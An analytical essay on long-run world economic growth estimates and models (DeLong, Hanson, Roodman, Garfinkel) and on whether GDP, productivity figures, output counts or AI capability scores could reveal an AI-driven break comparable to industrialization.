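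Maddison estimated output for a few benchmark years, starting with 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. The Maddison Project, a group of economic historians, continues his work. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) treats DeLong and the Maddison Project as the only serious candidates for a long-run world series. Both rely on McEvedy and Jones for early population, so they are not fully independent. They differ on whether world income per person rose or fell in the first millennium. In Maddison's figures, it falls from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000 and then rises to $566 in 1500. DeLong's method gives $404, $494 and $512 for the same years, so most of the gain comes in the first millennium.

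Later research has revised Maddison's regional figures too. Emanuele Felice's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* reports that European income in 1500 was probably above $1,000, compared with Maddison's $771. If so, Europe grew faster before 1500 and more slowly between 1500 and 1800, so its rise was more gradual. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* extends World Bank figures back from 1990 using the Maddison Project's growth rates, so its popular chart depends on these revisions.

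Some historians reject any attempt to estimate GDP back to antiquity. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* points out that people in the ancient world exchanged only a tiny fraction of goods and services for money. GDP is a sum of market values, but most ancient output had no market price.

### The price of light and new kinds of goods

In DeLong's best-known figures, income per person stays between about $90 and $200 for all of history up to 1800, then rises to $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. These figures include an adjustment for new kinds of goods, which makes the past look much poorer. He also publishes a series without the adjustment.

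| Year | Income per person, adjusted | Income per person, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | $109 | $404 |
| 1000 | $133 | $494 |
| 1500 | $138 | $512 |
| 1800 | $195 | $722 |
| 1850 | $300 | $788 |
| 1900 | $679 | $1,263 |
| 1950 | $1,622 | $2,138 |
| 2000 | $6,539 | $6,103 |

The argument for an adjustment comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who studied lighting in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996) because people want the same thing from a candle and a light bulb. Ordinary price indices follow the prices of candles, kerosene and electricity, and miss most of the gain when households switch from one to the next. Nordhaus instead estimated the price of the light itself. He burned firewood and an ancient type of oil lamp next to a light meter to measure how much light they gave.

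Nordhaus then converted the prices into working time. In 1800, an ordinary worker had to work more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, about what a bright household bulb gives in an hour, from tallow candles. In 1992, with a compact fluorescent bulb, it took less than half a second of work. Nordhaus concluded that conventional methods had overstated the growth in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Light is an extreme case, so he sorted other goods by how much they had changed and assumed smaller errors for most of them. By this rough calculation, real wages had risen between 40-fold and 190-fold since 1800, compared with 13-fold in conventional figures.

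DeLong's adjustment is simpler. He estimates that about three-quarters of world spending goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some economic models, the value of output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods available. If three-quarters of the kinds are new, there are four times as many as in 1800, so DeLong multiplies growth since then by four. He calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. Nordhaus's range implies a correction factor between three and fifteen, so four is near the low end.

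DeLong spreads the correction evenly over two centuries, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before. This creates a break in 1800 regardless of the other data. Income per person grew by 0.17 percent a year in the second half of the eighteenth century. In the first half of the nineteenth, it grew at the same rate without the correction and at 0.86 percent with it. Roodman leaves the correction out because the quality and variety of goods also improved in many places between 800 and 1800, and he has no way to measure by how much.

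### Total output and output per person

The next table gives annual growth rates calculated from DeLong's two series.

| Period | Total output, unadjusted | Total output, adjusted | Per person, unadjusted | Per person, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1–1000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
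| 1700–1800 | 0.56% | 0.56% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 1800–1900 | 1.15% | 1.84% | 0.56% | 1.25% |
| 1900–2000 | 2.93% | 3.62% | 1.58% | 2.26% |

Growth in total output speeds up in every period, so on a log chart output curves upward for thousands of years. Output per person is nearly flat until 1500 and then bends upward. Between 10,000 BCE and 1800, total output rose about 470-fold in the unadjusted series while output per person only doubled, so nearly all the early acceleration came from population growth.

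The nineteenth century's unadjusted rise in total output would have taken about 104 years longer at the eighteenth century's growth rate, so it barely counts as a large discontinuity on the AI Impacts scale. The delay would have been 222 years for output per person, or 621 years with the adjustment. The adjustment also changes which century has the bigger break in total output. Without it, the growth rate doubles in the nineteenth century and rises 2.5-fold in the twentieth, while with it, the rate rises 3.3-fold in the nineteenth and doubles in the twentieth.

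World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. To match the nineteenth century's acceleration on the unadjusted series, AI would have to double that rate to about 7 percent, which would be a modest target. On the adjusted series, AI would have to raise growth to about 14 percent.

### Hanson's sequence of eras

The economist Robin Hanson argues for separate eras in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He starts from DeLong's adjusted series, replaces the oldest population figures and extends the data to two million BCE. He assumes that several economies exist side by side, each growing at its own rate. The fastest-growing economy is too small to notice at first, but it eventually outgrows the others and determines the overall growth rate.

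In his first version, world output is the sum of four such economies. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, seems to be there mainly to smooth the passage from farming to industry. Hanson prefers a second version with three economies and a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual. If x is the output of the old economy and y that of the new one, the combined output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

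When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A large a makes the switch abrupt, and an a close to zero spreads it over a long period. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other.

| Era | Doubling time, sum of four | Starts to dominate | Doubling time, preferred version | Starts to dominate |
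|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions of the separate-eras model fit the data with an average error of under 2 percent. The best simple hyperbolic curve has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. The separate-eras model fits better partly because it has more adjustable parameters.

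The table also shows that the date when the industrial era began to dominate depends on the form of the model, since two versions using the same data put it at 1903 and 2020. In the preferred version, the world was still in the middle of a slow transition in 2000, and growth should have kept rising toward 11 percent a year. Hanson's formula implies average growth of about 5.3 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, enough to double output in 13 years, but output took 19 years to double. DeLong's allowance for new goods would close less than half of the gap.

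Hanson then asks when another era might begin and how fast it would be. He assumes future transitions will resemble past ones in how much output grows during an era and how much faster each era is than the last. In the preferred version, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. A third ratio, about 150, compares the growth of human hunting societies with the earlier evolution of larger animal brains. If the next era is faster than industry by one of these three ratios, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The sum of four economies gives a much wider range, from under three weeks to four years.

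Hanson's preferred version puts the start of the next era in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial era produces as many doublings of output as one of the previous two. Both dates had passed when he wrote. He concluded that a new era might come within a century, but he wrote in the abstract of the final version that the evidence only "weakly" suggests this. The caution is warranted because two or three transitions are a very small sample and brain size is not a measure of output.

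### Roodman's random acceleration

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, took the equation that von Foerster had fitted to population and applied it to world output. He used Maddison's income figures where they exist and $400 a person for 10,000 BCE, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose with population. That assumption can fail over short periods. In his series, income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death.

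Earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve and treated whatever it missed as separate errors. Roodman thought that history doesn't work this way, because a plague or a lucky invention also changes the growth that follows. He therefore borrowed a type of mathematics that economists use for share prices, in which a random shock arrives at every instant and feeds into everything after it. In simplified form, with Y for world output,

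growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Here s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that investment is. The term δ, which is negative in Roodman's estimates, accounts for the decay of what people have built or learned. The exponent B has the same role as in von Foerster's equation. For each date, Roodman calculates how likely the recorded output was, given output at the previous date. He then chooses the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that make the whole sequence most likely, giving less weight to the uncertain ancient figures.

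Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy twice as large grows about 46 percent faster. When he runs the model forward from 2019, half the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible.

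Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the research, also shows twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. In one, growth explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not taken off by 5000 CE. The date of industrialization in the model therefore depends largely on chance, at least when projected from 10,000 BCE.

Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution departed from the earlier acceleration. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.1, which is weak evidence on its own. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the model each time with data up to the previous date. Three such results in a row are unlikely to be chance, and Roodman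 concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than the model predicts.

The slow recent growth also delays the date when the model projects that GDP will become infinite. With Roodman's own series through 2000, that date is 2031. Adding data through 2019 moves it to 2047. With DeLong's series through 2000, the date is 2022.

The model also fits output per person much less well. The estimated B rises to 1.7, and the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. Roodman expected a poor fit, because people do not reinvest income per person in itself, and a one-variable model can't represent how population and income limit each other. Anyone who cites smooth acceleration as the pattern of economic history is therefore relying on total output.

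Roodman reads the result that output becomes infinite as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, not as a forecast. When he added a stock of natural resources that production uses up, output in his simulation shot upward and then collapsed to zero.

### Garfinkel's objection to the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel asked whether the figures before industrialization show any acceleration at all. He found very little support for the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition from slow to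 fast growth would explain that at least as well.

The early acceleration depends on an uncertain population estimate for 1 CE. By the standard figures, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in 1 CE, or 0.037 percent a year, and then to 425 million by 1500, or 0.061 percent a year. If the population in 1 CE was 255 million, 1.5 times the standard figure, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, and growth slows down instead. The HYDE database gives its own figure for that date a margin of error of 75 percent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the point about a factor of 1.5 in his reply to Garfinkel and accepted that the data for 1 to 1500 CE might be too noisy to use.

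Roodman tested how sensitive his model was to errors in the old data by raising or lowering all the figures together, with larger changes for earlier dates. The exponent stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the projected date between 2043 and 2050. This test does not address Garfinkel's objection, because an error in the figure for one date, but not in those for neighboring dates, can create or remove an acceleration, as in the calculation above.

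Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, as Kremer found, but growth accelerates with any B above zero, and the projected curve still reaches infinity, only later. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. When he fitted the equation to population before 1700, his range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value but includes steady growth, slowly accelerating growth and values close to Roodman's 0.55. The old data therefore don't settle whether B is above zero.

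Garfinkel leans toward a single transition for other reasons. Industrialization began in Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. If a larger population were the main cause of faster growth, we would expect China to have advanced faster. He adds that most economic historians describe a change in how growth worked, and that farming economies faced limits on energy and land that industrial ones escaped. South Korea has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, which shows how much institutions can hold an economy back.

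Christiano finds steady but irregular acceleration more plausible than three separate eras, because it needs fewer assumptions and because growth sped up over several centuries after 1500, which fits poorly with a sudden jump. Garfinkel replies that a real transition need not be tidy, and that American crops such as potatoes and corn gave the Old World an unusual boost at that time. Roodman objects to the eras on theoretical grounds: taken literally, Hanson's formula implies that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago but only recently became large enough to measure.

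### Growth in equal steps

Hanson and Roodman both assume that growth is best described in percentages. A more recent paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), questions this assumption. It analyzes productivity in many countries and periods and finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts instead of equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, it grows by 1 percent at first but only 0.5 percent once it reaches 200. The paper also finds that professional forecasts follow this pattern.

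*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), an earlier version of the research, looks further back and finds that the yearly gain in productivity increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These dates support the idea of separate eras, though with linear rather than exponential growth within each, and none matches the traditional start of the Industrial Revolution. The finding also makes a break easier for AI to achieve, because if productivity normally rises by a fixed amount each year, even a lasting return to steady percentage growth would be faster than the trend. But productivity is closer to output per person than to total output, so the result does not directly contradict Roodman's acceleration.

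### What the models imply for AI

On Roodman's curve, rapid growth from AI would be a return to an old trend. As in von Foerster's equation, the growth rate equals 1 ÷ (B × years left before infinity). With B at 0.55, infinity in 2047 and no random shocks, world growth should have been about 6.5 percent in 2019 and 8.7 percent in 2026. Actual growth has been far lower. If AI raised it to the 10 percent that Nadella mentioned, growth would be only a little above the curve but far above the trend since 1950.

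AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reaches a similar view from DeLong's unadjusted data. Growth rose with the size of the economy for most of history but fell well behind that trend during the twentieth century. One explanation is the demographic transition, which Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* helps account for both the acceleration of total output over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in leading countries over the last 150 years. AI might restart the acceleration by adding workers, as population growth did before richer families began having fewer children.

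On Hanson's model, AI would start a new era in which output might double within weeks. On the same model, early signs would appear in activities that are still small but growing unusually fast. The number of scientific journals, for example, doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. In Christiano's account of how this might work with AI, an automated part of the economy that doubled every year or two would add at least five percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of output. Starting from a thousandth of output, it would need about seven doublings to reach that share, and until then it would have little effect on world GDP.

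Garfinkel thinks history can inform forecasts about AI even if industrialization was a single transition with its own causes. He says that someone convinced of separate eras should still ask how likely another jump is after two earlier ones, and he would put the chance of at least one more above 50 percent. Roodman replied similarly that separate eras leave room for another jump, and that extending Hanson's pattern to the eras after it again projects infinite growth.

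In his "most important century" essays, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could automate research and cause explosive growth this century, which would make it the most important in history. He had cited Roodman's projection as support. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he says that the past data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously, and that he is far from confident about it. If better data ruled out the acceleration, he would turn to Hanson's eras, which also suggest a dramatic speed-up this century. Even in a slow new era, with output doubling every two years, there would be twenty doublings in forty years.

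Karnofsky also cites growth history as support for economic theories in which full automation leads to explosive growth. Those theories don't depend on the historical fit, but he thinks the case would be somewhat weaker without it. He uses the same history to answer people who say that growth has always been steady, so any forecast of a sharp change needs exceptional proof. Either model supports that answer, because growth was much slower before 1800 in both.

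The reply to the skeptics is the strongest of these uses because it requires only that growth rates have changed greatly before, which even Garfinkel accepts. The fallback to Hanson is much weaker. Karnofsky himself says there is no strong reason to expect new eras to follow a pattern, and Hanson's figures for the next era depend on three ratios and on a series that already includes DeLong's fourfold adjustment.

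## Measuring AI's effect with GDP, output counts and capability scores

How much AI would have to raise GDP to match industrialization depends on how the two are compared. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Crafts and Mills estimate that growth in Britain's income per person rose from 0.27 to 1.03 percent a year in 1822. The table shows how much AI would have to raise growth to match that change in an economy already growing by 2 percent a year.

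| Test | Britain, 1822–1913 | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple | Income per person grew 2.55-fold | The same multiple, which takes about 47 years at 2% without AI |
| Difference in growth rates | 0.76 percentage points | Growth of about 2.8% a year |
| Ratio of growth rates | 3.8 | Growth of nearly 8% a year |
| Extra years of progress | 256 years | Nearly 8% a year for 91 years, or about 69% a year for ten |

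The absolute rise in income per person is the easiest test for AI to pass. In DeLong's unadjusted series, world income per person rose by $541 in the nineteenth century. It would rise by the same amount in under six years if it grew from its 2000 level at the twentieth century's average rate.

Extra years of growth are much harder to achieve in a short time. Income would have to grow almost 200-fold to fit 256 extra years into the decade Hassabis has in mind. AI Impacts sets lower thresholds, under which growth of 4 percent a year over a decade would be a substantial discontinuity and 24 percent a year would be a large one.

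Economists and AI researchers often call growth in world output explosive when it exceeds 30 percent a year, a rate at which output doubles every 2.6 years. That is about eight times the growth rate of 2000–2019. In DeLong's unadjusted series, the growth rate only doubled in the nineteenth century, so AI could match industrialization on the ratio test with growth far below 30 percent. On the years test, growth of 30 percent a year would have to last about 17 years to match the nineteenth century's 104 extra years of progress.

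### Forecasts from 0.1 points to 30 percent

In 2024, MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast, that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the figure at 0.7 points. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, both forecasts use the same formula and differ only in the inputs. It essentially multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. If AI cut costs by 15 percent on 5 percent of the work, for example, productivity would rise by 0.75 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 points a year. A saving of 35 percent on 20 percent of the work would give 7 percent, or about 0.7 points a year. The formula leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention.

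Jason Furman of Harvard, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, expects AI to help raise growth in output per hour from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year. He calls this a normal pattern of growth and contrasts it with the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). His forecast exceeds industrialization on the difference test, because a rise of one percentage point is larger than the 0.76 points Britain gained in 1822. On the ratio test it falls far short, at 1.7 compared with 3.8.

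The high forecasts assume that AI can do the work of people and that companies can add AI workers much faster than a population grows. *GATE* (2025), an economic model by the research organization Epoch AI, represents this as a feedback loop. Investment in chips and research increases the available computing power, which allows AI to do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to be able to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They also ran a version with uncertain investors, weaker incentives for research, and workers who cannot move to new tasks. In that version, growth still reached 12 percent once AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

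The dates in these simulations are less reliable than the general pattern. The default run shows 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. GATE calculates what an ideal planner would invest, which for 2025 was $25 trillion, about half of all wages paid in the world. The early growth it projects therefore depends on far more AI spending than there is in the real economy.

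Other forecasters are less specific about the path. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, rates explosive growth by the end of the century about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

### Weak links

Forecasters disagree about how many tasks AI will do and how much the remaining tasks will limit total output. In 1993, Michael Kremer proposed an "O-ring" theory of production, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* although its other parts worked. If an economy works this way, output depends most on whatever is scarcest.

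Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to AI. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose AI did a set of tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, and those tasks now account for a share s of GDP. If nothing else changed,

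new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. The increase would be less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. GATE's default setting for labor tasks corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. The table applies that value to the whole economy to show how much the result depends on σ.

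| Share of GDP that AI does without limit | Output multiple, σ = 0.3 | Output multiple, σ = 0.5 | Output multiple, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 33% (about half of all labor) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 67% | 1.6 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 100 |

To match the 2.55-fold rise in British income per person between 1822 and 1913, AI would have to do about 89 percent of the economy's work in unlimited quantity if σ is 0.3, but only 46 percent if σ is 0.61. With either value, income could rise enormously once AI does nearly all the work.

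Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI automating research as well as production. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2.0 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

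In the second version, growth accelerates roughly as it would under von Foerster's equation with an exponent B of 1.06. With that exponent, an economy starting at 4.2 percent growth would reach infinity in about 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links.

The historical estimates behind these simulations are fragile. To estimate how quickly automation had spread, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge what share of each had been automated at different dates, a step they call heroic. By this measure, machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Halving the estimated speed of automation shrinks the gap to 0.1 points.

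Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model contains little that is specific to AI. New ideas improve all tasks together in the model, while real companies would direct research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no digital workers whose number could grow with investment, and no separate process by which AI improves AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, in which infinite growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

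The point about directed research is persuasive, because a task that limits everything else becomes very profitable to improve, but such a task may still be hard to improve. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Both sides accept that growth could explode if AI took over every task, so they disagree mainly about when, or whether, that will happen.

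GDP may be little help in settling this. In the slower simulation, GDP follows indistinguishable paths for 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or 3 percent of tasks always need people.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government's first estimate had been 3.4 percent. In that estimate, investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent and software investment at 9.6 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Explosive growth would be obvious even in one quarter, because at 30 percent a year output would rise by 6.8 percent in three months, compared with about 1.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

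Building data centers adds less to GDP than it costs. GDP covers only what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. When an American company buys $1 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by that amount, and GDP stays the same. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and imports had roughly equal and opposite effects on third-quarter growth.

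Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate AI's effect on GDP, assuming that companies imported 75 percent of the extra investment. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but he estimated that this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend, brought the total to about 0.6 percent. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes 1.3 percentage points of recent growth to AI investment, in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His figure is not directly comparable with Furman's, because Furman measures the level of GDP and Slok its growth.

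None of this spending shows whether AI makes workers more productive. Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody finds its chips useful. Output per hour is a better measure of the gains from using AI. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, though, and growth over the full year was 2.4 percent. The average since late 2019 is 2.3 percent, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore improved, but only to about its long-run average.

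AI's share of the recovery is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that most of the recovery began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small. Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. The economist Ilian Mihov sees no AI gain in total factor productivity in 2024 or 2025, as Furman's interviewer Feng also reports. Imas changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision of the data, and in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* he now sees signs of gains from AI. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. If AI caused that growth, the sector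 resembles the early cotton industry, which grew rapidly while the national total hardly moved.

Workers' share of output was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. One would expect this decline if AI were replacing labor as coal replaced land. But with so little sign of AI in total productivity, other causes probably explain most of the fall.

### How GDP can miss AI

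GDP can misrepresent AI's effect when AI lowers prices. Suppose companies spend $100 million a year on human translators, and AI begins supplying the same translations for $1 million. To calculate real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If they treat AI translation as the old service at a lower price, the index falls by 99 percent along with spending, and real output stays the same. If they treat it as a new product, as conventional indices did when households switched from candles to electric light, they miss the price drop, and translation output appears to fall by 99 percent. In either case, companies have $99 million a year to spend on other things. GDP will reflect that gain once the former translators produce something else.

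Once translation has a hundredth of its former weight in GDP, even a tenfold increase in its quantity would add little to the total. This index-number problem helps explain how computing power could grow 100 million-fold in about fifty years while American income per person kept growing by 2 percent a year.

Improvements in quality can also look like inflation. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If statisticians record the whole increase as a higher price for the same product, they will understate real output.

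Free services are harder to count in GDP because they have no price. A chatbot that earns nothing from its free users adds almost nothing to GDP through them, however much time it saves them. In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the missing value by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which for 82 million users comes to about $97 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of American GDP in 2024. People may answer differently when they won't actually lose the service, and the figure should be higher now that more people use better models.

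Much of AI's work also stays inside companies. If an AI system drafts a memo that one employee sends to another, nobody sells the memo, so GDP rises only if the company then sells more or better products. National accountants usually value software that companies write for their own use by what it cost to make. If AI halves the cost of writing a program, the program may enter GDP at half its former value even though it works just as well.

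Slow adoption delays real gains as well as measured ones. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveys executives, who report that AI use is already widespread but shallow. Measured gains are smaller than the gains these executives perceive. According to Furman, most companies hardly use AI, perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well, and the rest are still paying people to work out how. If ten employees in a company of a hundred spend a year redesigning its work around AI, they produce nothing for sale that year. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, then rises later if the redesign succeeds. Economists call this fall and later rise a J-curve.

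GDP misses some of AI's value, but the missing amount would have to be very large to hide a second industrial revolution. If AI had raised true growth in income per person from 2 percent to nearly 8 percent while official growth stayed at 2 percent, the unmeasured value would have to increase by nearly 6 percent of GDP every year. In the first year, that would be almost $2 trillion, about twenty times Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate for free AI services.

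### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects to GDP for a different reason. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that the most important date for anyone worried about AI is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk. That point could come before world GDP growth speeds up if, for example, AI systems gained decisive military or political influence while still producing a small part of world output. Muehlhauser made a similar point when he remarked that the effects of industrialization may have been all but guaranteed by 1810.

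The existence of weak links supports Kokotajlo's case. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may delay the benefits of AI but bring some of the dangers forward. Faster growth requires AI to take over the vast majority of tasks, but an attacker has to break only one link. A model that is superhuman at programming and poor at everything else could help criminals hack the financial system while adding little to GDP.

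The argument for using GDP is that a large benefit should eventually show up in what people produce and buy. Kishtainy recalls Robert Solow's remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", which people now usually cite to warn against expecting gains too soon. But computers raised productivity growth within a decade of the remark, and many inventions that never showed up in the statistics were minor. If companies used AI intensively for twenty years and output per hour still grew by 2 percent a year, it would be hard to maintain that AI had transformed the economy.

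Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all, so today's figures are weak evidence about its eventual economic effect, as Britain's figures in 1830 were about industrialization's. They are even weaker evidence about who holds power, which is Kokotajlo's concern. But they are evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy.

### Code, theorems and test scores

Counts of what AI produces respond faster than GDP, but they vary with the stage of production measured. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. At those rates, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have improved existing programs, but the pattern is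 consistent with weak links, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find users. If software is 2 percent of the economy and each new release is worth as much as an old one, 30 percent more releases would add about 0.6 percent to GDP.

Mathematics has a much sharper break. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992–2025. The earlier record for a single year was four, so the recent annual pace is 16 times the record. Measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, the discontinuity is at least 33 years, because 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years at the average pace of 1992–2025. This counts as substantial, but not large, on the AI Impacts scale.

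The count gives every problem the same weight, and it cannot keep rising, since the same pace would exhaust the other 68 problems in about 13 months. Ranking by mentions may also leave out problems that mathematicians solved before many papers had discussed them, which would make the past look less productive than it was. Few people pay for a proof, so even solving every problem on the list would hardly change GDP unless the results later led to new products.

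The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many AI tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The set of tests changes over that time because models reach the top of the old ones and new ones are needed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additions to its benchmark collection in July, seven of which feed into the index.

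A point on this scale measures a difference between models, and zero has no special meaning. A rise from 160 to 174 is an increase of 9 percent, but if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same models would be at 60 and 74, an increase of 23 percent. Multiples and percentage growth rates are therefore useless here. A discontinuity can still be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. At 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would be a sudden jump of about 140 points beyond the trend. If the index keeps rising steadily at that rate, it shows fast progress without a discontinuity, whatever that progress does to the economy.

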